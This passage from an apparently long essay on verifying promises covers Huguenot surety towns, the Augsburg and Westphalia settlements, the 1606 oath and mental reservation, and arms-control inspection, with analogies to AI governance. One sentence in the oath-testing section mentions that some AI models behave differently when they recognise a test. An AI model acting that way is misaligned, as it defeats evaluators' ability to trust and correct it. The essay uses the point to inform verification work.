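This disagreement affects what better information could have done for the Huguenots. If Crouzet is right, Huguenots who could have read the king's mind in 1570 would have stayed away from Paris. If Jouanna is right, the same inspection would have shown that the king was sincere and encouraged more of them to come to the wedding. His promise might still not have survived a change of circumstances, and only an inspection on 23 August would have warned them. Neither inspection would have told them much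 about their neighbours, who had promised nothing and did most of the killing.

Charles defended his decision by saying that the leaders had been preparing a surprise attack and that he had punished them as rebels, not heretics. Memories of Meaux must have made this easier to believe. In September he promised to protect the surviving Huguenots, but he soon cut back the freedoms he had granted in 1570. He would let obedient Protestants keep their private beliefs but would not trust them with public office. From then on the Huguenots wanted guarantees that did not depend on his word.

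### Fortified towns as a substitute for trust

The Huguenots already had a model in the peace of 1570, which had let them keep four fortified towns, La Rochelle, Montauban, Cognac and La Charité, for two years. Historians call these *places de sûreté*, or surety towns. According to Musée protestant's *Third war of religion (1568-1570)*, the king paid for the garrisons, and Catholics were furious that he had given up control of four towns to rebels.

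A surety town gave Huguenots somewhere to flee if their neighbours turned on them. It also gave the king a reason to keep the edict, because he would have to besiege the town if he broke it. *Une solution armée de coexistence* (Souriac, 2009) traces how Huguenot demand for these towns grew. They obtained eight in 1576 and about fifteen in 1577. In 1598 Henry of Navarre, who had become King Henri IV and converted to Catholicism, agreed to pay for Protestant garrisons in 80 places for eight years. He also let towns and private owners keep their own guards and walls at almost 500 more places.

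Élie Benoist, a Huguenot historian, explained the reasoning in a work published in 1693, writing that princes who followed Rome kept their word only to those they feared. People who believed this were hard to reassure, but a garrison could protect them whether or not the ruler felt bound by promises to heretics, and it offered some protection against his successor too. The surety towns were therefore a commitment in the strict sense, because they made the edict riskier to break.

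Henri resisted for months. In March 1597 he told the Huguenots' assembly that if he gave them garrisons, he would have to give the same to the Catholic towns nearby, and that this would treat the division among his subjects as permanent. He also worried that walls strong enough to hold off a persecuting king could shelter a rebellion. Some of the Huguenots' towns were in majority-Protestant regions, which suggests that they wanted to preserve their military strength as well as find refuge. Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Henri's son Louis XIII, later called the result a state within the state.

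The legal guarantee was weaker than the towns' fortifications. Henri granted the towns in a secret brevet, a personal warrant that he did not submit to the Parlement of Paris, the high court that registered royal laws. Another brevet, printed with Henri IV's *Édit de Nantes*, gave the Huguenots 45,000 écus a year for "secret affairs" that he did not wish to name. Each time the grant of towns ran out, the Huguenots had to ask him or his son to renew it. Benoist said that Catholics could have prevented these renewals simply by living peacefully with Protestants and observing the edicts. But while the garrisons remained, nobody could tell whether Catholics were keeping the peace out of goodwill or because of the soldiers. The Huguenots' assemblies always judged it too early to disarm, and the Crown kept extending the grant until 1625.

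In 1621 Louis XIII marched through western France. The Huguenot assembly at La Rochelle called for resistance, but almost every surety town on his route submitted, and some governors bargained for rewards. Further south, the town council of Castres followed the rebel Duke of Rohan reluctantly, and in 1628 one of his officers had to storm the town to make it join him again. The councillors had grown prosperous in peacetime and wanted good relations with their Catholic neighbours. Their case suggests that trust had grown locally while the party leadership and the Crown still feared each other. Louis took the last of the towns in 1629, but the Edict of Nantes survived until his son revoked it in 1685.

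### The disputed texts of the Peace of Augsburg

The Holy Roman Empire was a union of several hundred German and neighbouring territories under an elected emperor. Its princes made peace over religion at Augsburg on 25 September 1555. Each secular prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, but Calvinism had no legal protection. The peace prevented a general religious war in Germany for over sixty years, far longer than any French edict before Nantes lasted. However, the parties never agreed on how to interpret its terms on Church lands.

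Many German territories belonged to bishops and abbots who ruled them as princes. Catholics insisted that any such ruler who became Lutheran must resign so that a Catholic could replace him. The Lutheran princes refused to accept this rule, known as the ecclesiastical reservation. Ferdinand, who was negotiating for his brother, Emperor Charles V, put it into the peace on his own authority, so Lutherans could say afterwards that they had never agreed to it.

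Ferdinand issued a separate declaration the day before the peace to make the rule easier for them to bear. It protected knights and towns in the bishops' lands that had practised Lutheranism for some time. He left the declaration out of the published text, and few people knew about it for almost two decades. When Catholic rulers began to restore their religion in places such as Fulda in the 1570s, Protestants appealed to the declaration, and Catholics questioned whether it was genuine.

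Better information could have resolved that quarrel, since nobody could have called the document a forgery if Ferdinand had deposited a sealed copy with the Empire's supreme court. Its legal force would still have been uncertain, because the published peace ruled out later declarations that changed its terms, and Ferdinand had used the document itself to try to exempt it from that rule. The Protestants faced the most basic of the three doubts, whether the other side considered the promise binding, and the Catholics had a respectable legal argument that it was not.

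The dispute over the reservation involved hardly any hidden facts. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, so his success would have given Protestants four of the seven votes. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out. Further north, Protestant princes took over bishoprics such as Magdeburg without much resistance, and many rulers closed monasteries and kept their land. They did this openly. Each side saw what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether the peace allowed it.

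The parties lost the judge they needed to decide between these readings. A commission of princes reviewed the supreme court's decisions, and in 1588 Magdeburg's ruler was due to sit on it. Catholics would not recognise a Protestant in that seat, and the reviews stopped. In 1608 the Catholic majority at the Diet, the Empire's assembly, would renew the Peace of Augsburg only if Protestants returned all the Church land they had taken since 1552. Several Protestant princes formed an armed alliance that May, and Catholic princes formed one the following year.

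By 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II had beaten his Protestant opponents in the war that began over Bohemia in 1618. On 6 March he issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to give back the Church lands they had taken since 1552, enforced the ecclesiastical reservation and rejected the declaration that his grandfather Ferdinand had issued in 1555. Ferdinand II presented this as the correct reading of the peace of 1555, and he may well have believed it. To Protestants, including Lutherans who had stayed loyal to him, it showed what a Catholic emperor would do with an ambiguous promise once he was strong enough. By then they doubted how he would act in the future, and inspecting his intentions would have confirmed their doubts.

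Greater openness might even have prevented the peace of 1555. Its negotiators could sign because each side hoped that its own reading of the disputed passages would eventually win. If they had known exactly how their opponents meant to apply those passages, they would have had to settle the question of Church lands at once or go on fighting.

### The remedies of 1648

The treaties of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War in 1648 without settling which reading of the Peace of Augsburg had been right. For most of the disputed Church lands, the negotiators gave each property to the religion that had held it on 1 January 1624. A court could use records and witnesses to establish who had occupied a monastery in 1624. The treaties also extended legal protection to Calvinists and stopped the Catholic majority at the Diet from outvoting Protestants on religious questions.

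The negotiators addressed the doubt about whether a promise binds with a clause listing the arguments that nobody may ever use against the peace. In the English text of the treaty signed at Münster, *Treaty of Westphalia*, the list includes canon law, decrees of Church councils, agreements with popes, dispensations, absolutions, the edict of 1629 and any protest, past or future. The Hussites had obtained a shorter promise of this kind before they went to Basel.

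Pope Innocent X protested in the brief *Zelo domus Dei*, declaring void every part of the treaties that harmed the rights of the Church. His representative at the negotiations, Fabio Chigi, later Pope Alexander VII, had been objecting in writing since the winter of 1645–46. Régibeau studied the letters of the Pope's ambassadors in Madrid, Paris, Brussels and Vienna, and found that their reactions varied with their local concerns.

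The clause made the Pope's protest a weaker excuse for breaking the treaty, although it could not bind anyone who thought the whole treaty, and therefore the clause, void. A Catholic prince who cited the protest to justify taking back a bishopric would be using an argument that he or his predecessor had publicly given up, so other Catholic rulers did not have to accept it. Protestants no longer had to find out what he privately believed about promises to heretics, though they still had to worry about whether he would attack.

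The treaties of Westphalia relied on a mutual guarantee. Every party had to defend each article "against anyone, without distinction of religion" (quoted in Library of Congress, *The Peace of Westphalia*, 2017). The injured party first had to seek a friendly settlement or go to court. If the dispute remained unresolved after three years, all the others had to help, with force if necessary. Catholic France and Lutheran Sweden were both guarantors, so an emperor who tried to repeat the edict of 1629 risked war with powers of either faith.

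*The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia* traces this arrangement's influence on European diplomacy into the late eighteenth century. The arrangement's weakness was that the guarantors judged for themselves when someone had broken the peace. In 1757 France and Sweden invoked the guarantee when they went to war with Prussia, which had invaded Saxony the year before. Sweden also hoped to recover land in Pomerania that it had lost to Prussia a generation earlier.

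## Oaths as tests of hidden intentions

Forty years before Westphalia, the English government tried to find out what its Catholic subjects privately believed about their promises, which the Westphalia negotiators did not try to do with Catholic princes. In November 1605 the government uncovered the Gunpowder Plot, a plan by a group of Catholics to blow up King James I and Parliament. Most English Catholics had nothing to do with the plot, but the king wanted to know which of them might join another. In 1606 Parliament approved an oath of allegiance that was supposed to identify them.

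### How an oath makes a statement believable

Someone who swears an oath calls on God to witness a statement and to punish him if it is false. The threatened punishment works like a deposit that he loses if he is caught lying, and it has to be larger when he is less likely to be caught. Nearly everyone in seventeenth-century Europe believed that God notices every perjury. Believers were therefore certain that a lie would be discovered, so the punishment only had to outweigh the gain from cheating, and most of them feared damnation far more than this required.

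An oath could therefore provide evidence about things no witness could see, such as a person's intentions. The hearer had to be confident that the swearer feared God, but did not have to share the swearer's religion.

An oath doesn't work as a test on people who don't fear God's punishment. *Triplici nodo, triplex cuneus* (1607), the unsigned book in which James defended his oath, quotes a Church council held at Toledo a thousand years earlier. The council condemned people who swore loyalty to their kings while planning treachery, undeterred by God's curse on those who swear deceitfully. An oath also fails if the swearer fears God but thinks he has found a way to mislead people without committing perjury. His oath is then no more reliable than his ordinary word, because he expects no punishment.

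### What the oath of 1606 required

The oath targeted the Pope's claim that he could depose kings, which Pius V had used against Elizabeth I. Those who took it had to deny that the Pope could depose James, authorise a foreign prince to invade, release subjects from their allegiance or permit them to take up arms. They promised to defend James even if the Pope excommunicated him, and to report any treason they heard of. They also had to reject as "impious and heretical" the doctrine that subjects may depose or murder a prince whom the Pope has excommunicated or deprived of his crown.

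Two further clauses protected the oath itself. In one, the swearer declared that nobody, including the Pope, could absolve him from it. In the other, he said he was using the words in their plain and common sense, "without any equivocation, or mental evasion, or secret reservation whatsoever". The government had a particular reason to add the second clause, because at the plotters' trial in January 1606 the prosecution had produced a manuscript, *A Treatise of Equivocation*, which explained how a Catholic could mislead a hostile questioner without sinning.

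### Equivocation and mental reservation

Henry Garnet, the head of the Jesuits in England, had written the treatise in the 1590s. The authorities captured him in January 1606 and tried him in March for his part in the plot. He admitted he had known about it but said he had tried to prevent it.

In the strict sense, equivocation means using words with more than one ordinary meaning and expecting the hearer to choose the wrong one. Raymond of Peñafort, a medieval canon lawyer, thought a householder could tell murderers looking for his guest that the man was "not at home", which might mean only that he was not at home to them. A careful questioner can defeat this trick by asking something more precise.

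Mental reservation means finishing a spoken statement in one's mind, so that the whole statement is true but the hearer is misled. The spoken words need not have a second meaning. Asking more precise questions doesn't help, because the speaker can silently add something to every answer, even while swearing that he has no secret reservation. People at the time often used the word equivocation for both mental reservation and the use of ambiguous words. The Jesuits did not invent mental reservation, which the Spanish canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta had already defended in a work published in Rome in 1584.

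Wake (2011), in *'A monster shapeless'*, quotes an example from Garnet's treatise. Someone asks a Catholic whether John at Style (a stock name in legal examples, like John Doe) is in a certain place. The Catholic knows that he is, but answers "I know not" and silently adds "to th'end for to tell you", meaning that he does not know it for the purpose of telling the questioner. Garnet considered the full statement true and reasoned that, because God hears thoughts as well as words, the speaker does not lie to God, whatever other people may think. If Garnet was right, the speaker had no divine punishment to fear, and an oath would not have made his answer more reliable.

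Garnet's trial provided a real case. Francis Tresham, one of the plotters, had confessed that Garnet was involved in earlier negotiations with Spain. In December 1605, shortly before he died, Tresham dictated a retraction saying he had neither seen nor heard from Garnet for sixteen years. The *Calendar of State Papers Domestic* records that Tresham's cousin Anne Vaux told investigators he had often visited her and Garnet, and that Garnet signed her statement as true. When the prosecutor, Sir Edward Coke, raised the contradiction, Garnet answered, "I think he meant to equivocate."

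Under Garnet's theory, Tresham might have silently finished his sentence with words like "in any way that I must tell you about". Nobody could know whether he did this or simply lied. The case was damaging because Tresham was dying and expected to face God within days, which should have given him the strongest possible reason to tell the truth.

Garnet also damaged his own credibility. On 5 March he denied having held private conversations in the Tower with a fellow Jesuit, Edward Oldcorne, although two eavesdroppers had reported one and Oldcorne had admitted to the conversations. The day after his trial he wrote that he would feel justified in equivocating at his death if doing so could clear another Jesuit, John Gerard, of involvement in the treason. On the scaffold he insisted that he was not equivocating, but by then his listeners had little reason to believe him. His friends also had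 doubts. When Vaux learned in March that he had known of the plot, she wrote that she was sorry, because he had often assured her otherwise.

### Whether an unjust questioner has a right to the truth

The defenders of mental reservation were responding to a real dilemma. Sheltering a Catholic priest was punishable by death under English law, so a Catholic who truthfully told a magistrate where a priest was hiding could send both the priest and his host to the gallows. Silence might give them away too, and most Catholic theologians taught that lying was always a sin.

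Garnet accepted that a witness must answer plainly when the questioning is lawful. In his view, it was lawful only if the questioner was a legitimate superior with authority over both the witness and the matter in question, followed a just law, and investigated only offences that were already public. If any of these conditions was missing, the questioner had no right to the information, and the witness could withhold it through a silent reservation. The requirement that an offence already be public resembles the modern protection against forced self-incrimination. Garnet later added that equivocation was justified only for a good purpose, and that people should reveal treason by any means short of breaking the secrecy of confession.

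These conditions make the doctrine much narrower than its enemies claimed, but the witness decides whether they have been met. A devout Catholic witness would probably think the laws against priests unjust, so an English judge enforcing them could not rely on the witness's answers. The oath of allegiance had a worse problem, because it was meant to test whether people accepted the king's authority. Under Garnet's rules, someone who thought the Pope could remove that authority might also conclude that the king's officers had no right to a truthful answer.

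Henry Mason, a Protestant clergyman, called equivocation "lying under a colour of Truth". Immanuel Kant later made a similar but more general objection, that if everyone felt free to make false promises when in difficulty, nobody would believe a promise, and making one would be pointless. Wake applies this argument to equivocation.

The defenders could reply that they allowed reservations only in special circumstances, so merchants could go on trusting each other's contracts. Garnet himself warned that without limits the practice would destroy the bonds of society. This answer is reasonable for everyday dealings, but it offers little comfort to hostile religious communities, because each may regard the other's courts and rulers as unjust. Even Becanus's rule that a person's words must match his thoughts would not have reassured a Protestant who suspected that silent additions counted as part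 of the words.

Rome eventually rejected the broader forms of the doctrine. Chiericato's *Decisiones Sacramentales, Theologicæ, Canonicæ, & Legales* dates Pope Innocent XI's condemnation to 2 March 1679. One condemned proposition held that a man could swear he had not done something he had in fact done, provided he silently meant something else. Another held that someone who had obtained public office by bribery could take the king's usual oath with a mental reservation. Catholic theologians could still defend ambiguous answers whose true meaning a listener might work out from the words or the circumstances.

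The ruling came more than seventy years too late for Garnet's contemporaries. Like Becanus's treatise, it was written for Catholics, who now learned that God would treat such an oath as perjury. Catholics who accepted the ruling once again had a reason to answer truthfully, but anyone willing to commit perjury could still pass the test.

### Why loyal Catholics might refuse

Pope Paul V forbade Catholics to take the oath in a letter of 22 September 1606. He wrote that the oath contained many things contrary to faith and salvation, but did not identify them. James complained that he might have changed or explained the offending words if the Pope had named them. Many English Catholics, including George Blackwell, the archpriest in charge of England's ordinary Catholic clergy, thought that the letter was a forgery or that Rome had acted on bad information. Blackwell took the oath after his arrest,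 and in 1607 the Pope sent a second letter confirming the first.

Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading Jesuit theologian, wrote to Blackwell to explain what was wrong with the oath. He compared it to a trick attributed to the Roman emperor Julian, who had images of pagan gods put in his portraits. Christians who bowed to the portraits, as custom required, also worshipped the gods. Those who noticed and refused were punished for insulting the emperor. Bellarmine thought the oath similarly combined a promise of civil obedience with a denial of the Pope's authority over the Church.

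James replied that Bellarmine had confused the new oath with the older Oath of Supremacy, which made the king the supreme judge in Church matters as well as civil ones. He wrote that the older oath separated Catholics from Protestants, while the new one was meant to separate peaceful Catholics from the plotters' sympathisers. He listed what anyone who rejected the new oath's clauses would have to believe, including that the Pope could license Catholics to attack the king.

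In his list, James assumes that anyone who will not swear to a statement must believe the opposite. But a Catholic might think it wrong to depose a king and still hesitate to call the opposite view heresy, since the Church had never condemned it. The clause also combined deposing a king with murdering him. Bellarmine insisted that no pope had ever ordered a prince's murder, so he could have denounced such murders while defending the Pope's power to depose.

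A group of Catholic priests had tried to offer a narrower assurance in 1603. Their declaration, described in New Advent's Catholic encyclopedia, promised loyalty and denied the Pope any use of the deposing power. The Jesuit Robert Persons argued in *The Judgement of a Catholic Englishman, Living in Banishment for His Religion* (1608) that several clauses of James's oath contradicted Catholic belief. He added that English Catholics would willingly promise ordinary allegiance, and that no pope had forbidden it.

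Historians disagree about what the government wanted from the oath. *The Contested Appropriation of George Gervase's Martyrdom* (2018) sets out the dispute. Johann Sommerville thinks James sought protection from violence, and that Catholics refused because they regarded the pope's power to depose rulers as part of their faith. Michael Questier argues that the oath's drafters knew Catholics disagreed about that power and added the charge of heresy to divide them. He points out that officials gave the oath to known moderates, which would make little sense if they were looking only for traitors. Stefania Tutino agrees with Sommerville that the oath was meant to distinguish loyal Catholics from traitors, but thinks it also gave the king a kind of spiritual authority.

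Whatever its purpose, the oath became harder to interpret once the Pope banned it. Lazo (2015) observes in *Catholic Loyalty in Jacobean England* that the ban forced Catholics to disobey either their Church or their king. Someone who refused the oath could now be a potential rebel or just a Catholic who obeyed the Pope in religious matters.

### Who passes a test of words

Stricter wording can make an oath a worse test. Suppose that out of a hundred Catholics, 90 would stay loyal if the Pope deposed James and 10 would rebel. The government first asks for a simple promise of obedience. All 90 loyal Catholics swear it, and so do eight of the rebels, who silently make an exception. The other two rebels are too scrupulous to do this, so they refuse. Rebels make up about 8 percent of those who swore, and everyone who refused is a threat.

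The government then adds a clause calling the Pope's doctrine heretical. The eight deceitful rebels swear again, since they can make a silent exception to this clause too. But 40 of the loyal Catholics refuse because they cannot honestly say the words. Rebels are now 8 of the 58 who swore, or about 14 percent, and 40 of the 42 who refused are loyal. A king who trusted those who swore and punished those who refused would have done better with the simpler oath.

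These numbers depend on all eight being willing to swear to anything, but some equivocators were more careful. The Spanish Jesuit Tomás Sánchez ruled out mental reservation when a profession of faith was demanded, even by a heretic. If five of the eight followed that rule and regarded the new clause as such a profession, they would refuse too. Rebels would then be 3 of the 53 who had sworn, or about 6 percent. The stricter oath would have made the swearers more trustworthy as a group, but 40 of the 47 people who refused it and risked punishment would still be loyal. It also could not catch the remaining three rebels, who would say whatever they had to, much as some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

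George Gervase, a Benedictine priest, refused the oath several times before his execution in April 1608. When the sheriff asked him again at the gallows, he still refused, but offered to swear any oath that did not harm his conscience or the Catholic faith. The Venetian ambassador thought that the authorities would normally have reprieved him, and blamed the Pope's letter for provoking them into demanding the oath. Gervase might well have lived if he had been willing to swear with a silent exception.

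Gervase's questioners asked whether the Pope could depose princes, and he answered that the Pope could depose all the kings in the world. He held the belief that James feared, so he was not just a loyal subject caught by bad drafting. But the oath could not show whether he would ever have acted on that belief, or what Blackwell, who swore as a prisoner, would have done if the Pope had called on Catholics to rebel.

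## Arms agreements and violations that could not be seen

Arms inspectors usually look for objects, such as missiles or the debris of an explosion, which are easier to find than the Catholic beliefs that King James's officials wanted to know about. But governments can bury objects, move them or pass them off as something harmless. In 1963 fear of secret violations helped keep the nuclear powers from banning all nuclear tests. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for almost twenty years. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons but could not prove it, and the United States and its allies invaded. In two treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspections reduced the fear of violations enough for both sides to accept limits, at least for a time.

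### The nuclear test ban talks

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban* records that they agreed to rely on sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves, which travel through the ground. Some debris from an open-air test drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it, but an underground test is much easier to hide. Brown and Bethe's *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground* points out that a fully contained explosion sends out no radio signal, releases no radioactivity and makes little recognisable sound. Other countries can detect it only from its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

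An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so every seismograph should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Analysts could tell the difference when the signal was strong, but at distant stations a weak first movement was lost in the ground's ordinary trembling. The Geneva scientists estimated that each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes on land would look the same as underground explosions of about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* adds that an inspection team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles, because the instruments could not locate an event precisely.

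American research soon made the problem look worse. Underground tests in late 1958 produced weaker signals than the scientists had assumed, and in 1959 American physicists calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large enough cavity would weaken the signal much further.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had meanwhile stopped testing and begun to negotiate a permanent ban. According to TIME's *World test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the Americans were asking for 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. The Soviet Union had announced that August that it would resume testing, and by November both superpowers were testing again.

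Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev returned to the idea of inspections in December 1962. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that he believed he was accepting an American offer. Soviet officials had concluded from two conversations with the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, that Washington would settle for two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The conversations were informal and had no interpreter.

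In February 1963 the Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections. In a conversation recorded in a National Security Archive document, the president's brother Robert Kennedy said that Khrushchev could not understand why Washington would not accept two or three, and that Washington could not understand why he would not agree to seven. An April news report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a Western compromise, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, but this also failed.

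By a rough calculation, the extra four inspections would have about doubled the chance of catching secret tests in a given year. The calculation assumes that Soviet territory produced 50 unexplained events a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one. With three visits a year, the chance of missing all five tests is 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48, or about 72 percent, so inspectors would catch the violation 28 percent of the time. With seven visits, they would catch it 55 percent of the time. If the secret testing went on for three years, the chance of catching it at least once would be 62 percent with three visits a year and 91 percent with seven.

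Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the calculation does not show whether a government needs 91 percent or can accept 62. That depends on how much a rival could gain from a few undetected tests and how much the rival would fear exposure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that, in the actual negotiations, both seven and three were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismologists' figures. For the Soviet government, each additional visit also gave foreigners another chance to spy.

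Better seismographs might not have produced a full ban, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. America's military chiefs had wanted to resume testing since 1961, and in August 1963, the month of the signing, the Pentagon began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. People who would have opposed the ban anyway could cite the lack of inspections as their reason.

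When the final talks began in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections. The negotiators turned to a draft that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and finished within two weeks. Each country could monitor these tests from outside the other's territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. The omission also let the arms race continue, since underground testing became routine, according to a second National Security Archive collection.

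Countries negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, with a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but it has never entered into force. Disputes over testing now concern much smaller explosions. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing.

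### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, even one into its own conduct. The American government had renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. It therefore had less reason to insist on verification than in the test ban talks.

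The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. Many of its institutes also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox, as did separate army laboratories. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

A civilian cover was convincing because the same equipment can make either a vaccine or a weapon. The convention allows disease agents in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, so an inspector who found a fermenter full of anthrax bacteria would still have to judge what the bacteria were for. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes the same difficulty in AI, where one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

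In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accidental release from the laboratory, but some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The United States never made a formal complaint to the Security Council. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier thought the Soviet account believable, took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in 1994.

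Other governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. By his own account, Alibek had long assumed that the Americans were hiding a similar programme, which made his work seem like a necessary defence. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them disused, but his superiors still wanted a report saying that the American programme continued.

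From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and allow visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that a determined cheat could get past the inspectors, and that honest countries would expose commercial secrets and their defences against germ attack. The first objection was reasonable, because a weapons laboratory can easily pass as a vaccine plant. But even imperfect visits might have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder and more expensive to hide.

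Germany had evaded arms limits under much closer supervision after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927, so the army moved some of its forbidden activities abroad. It trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union and later tank crews near Kazan, while a German-backed firm in the Netherlands designed submarines. Inspectors in Germany could not have found any of this, but British and German newspapers were reporting on the army's Soviet connections by the end of 1926. The Allies withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later anyway.

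### Iraq and the problem of proving an absence

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Severe economic sanctions would continue at least until the inspectors were satisfied, and the Council would then decide whether to lift them.

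In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) reconstructs Iraq's response from captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and inspectors. She describes a government that expected to suffer either way. New admissions made the Council less likely to lift the sanctions, and continued denial also kept them in place.

Iraq created much of this problem in the first few months. In a lecture on her research, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explains that Iraqi weapons scientists advised a full confession because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, decided to admit only what he thought foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment usable only for making nuclear weapons. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme, then admitted it a few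 days later.

Iraq's government still had weapons that the inspectors knew nothing about, and it feared an attack if it revealed them. It secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991 and told the inspectors in March 1992. According to an account by the inspectors, republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq's first declaration listed 48 operational missiles but left out another 85 and all of its biological weapons. In a letter of November 1997, Iraq said it had made no written or visual records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it to anyone.

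Inspectors could dig up fragments of missiles, but they could not tell how much of a chemical Iraq had poured into the ground. Even when Iraq had destroyed what it claimed, it often gave a false account of how. For example, it claimed to have blown up a group of missile launchers in July 1991, but aerial photographs showed nothing had happened at the site that month. In 1997, after coaching its witnesses for six years to support the false story, Iraq changed the date to October 1991. The inspectors asked how they could certify the rest of an account that contained errors like this.

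Finding one hidden warhead proves that a country has broken its promise, but finding none proves little unless the search would probably have found any that existed. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq still has weapons, and that each round of inspections would have a 50 percent chance of finding them if they existed. After five rounds that find nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 11 percent. If it thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that each round would have only a 10 percent chance of finding them, it should lower its estimate only to about 70 percent.

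Iraq's early lies made hidden weapons seem more likely and an empty warehouse less reassuring. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to keep its options open, not because it feared revealing past misconduct. Braut-Hegghammer considers this conclusion sensible at the time, but the agency never seriously reconsidered it. Some UN inspectors did, and in 1992 they privately told Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that what remained was essentially accounting. They suggested that Iraq might be afraid of looking weak to its neighbours, especially Iran.

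Later confessions made Iraq look worse. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents but claimed, absurdly, that it had never put them into weapons. Kamel fled to Jordan the following month. The government did not know what he would reveal, so it gave the inspectors its hidden documents, some of them decades old. Sceptical members of the Security Council took this as proof that Iraq was always hiding something. Iraqi leaders kept hoping that a little more cooperation would end the sanctions. They lost that hope in 1997, when, according to Braut-Hegghammer, the American secretary of state said Washington would not lift the sanctions whatever Iraq did. The inspectors left at the end of 1998.

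Inspectors returned in November 2002, when Iraq was under threat of war. Senior Iraqis now ordered full cooperation, but some of their staff did not believe the order or refused to obey it. A few had hidden documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Saddam's own ministers doubted him when he said there were no weapons. Officials also told soldiers never to mention nerve gas over the radio, so that nobody could misinterpret their messages, but foreign governments took this as a sign that Iraq was clearing away evidence.

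After the invasion of March 2003, American troops found old chemical shells from before 1991 but none of the active weapons programmes that Washington had described. Investigators also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once the sanctions ended. A perfect search of Iraq in 2002 would have shown what weapons he had, but not what he would do later. Proof might not have prevented the war either. Amer al-Saadi, the official who presented Iraq's case in public, thought by early 2003 that war was coming regardless. He still suggested ways to resolve the remaining questions, and the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, considered some of them feasible within months.

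South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret, but it persuaded inspectors that it had done so. In 1993 it announced that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. Its enrichment plant had kept operating records, which inspectors used to check how much bomb material the country had produced. South Africa also had good political reasons to be open, and no war threatened it. But even an equally honest Iraqi official could not have given inspectors such records, because Iraq did not have them.

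An AI developer that promised to delete a dangerous program could not prove afterwards that no copy survived, unless it had kept trustworthy records from the beginning. For a possible agreement between the United States and China on large AI training runs, Daley proposes that computing centres generate records that nobody could alter unnoticed. An agreement signed today would still leave doubt about anything copied before the record-keeping started.

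### Inspectors at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each side could watch the other's missiles being destroyed and could also make short-notice visits, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10, for a total of 185 over thirteen years.

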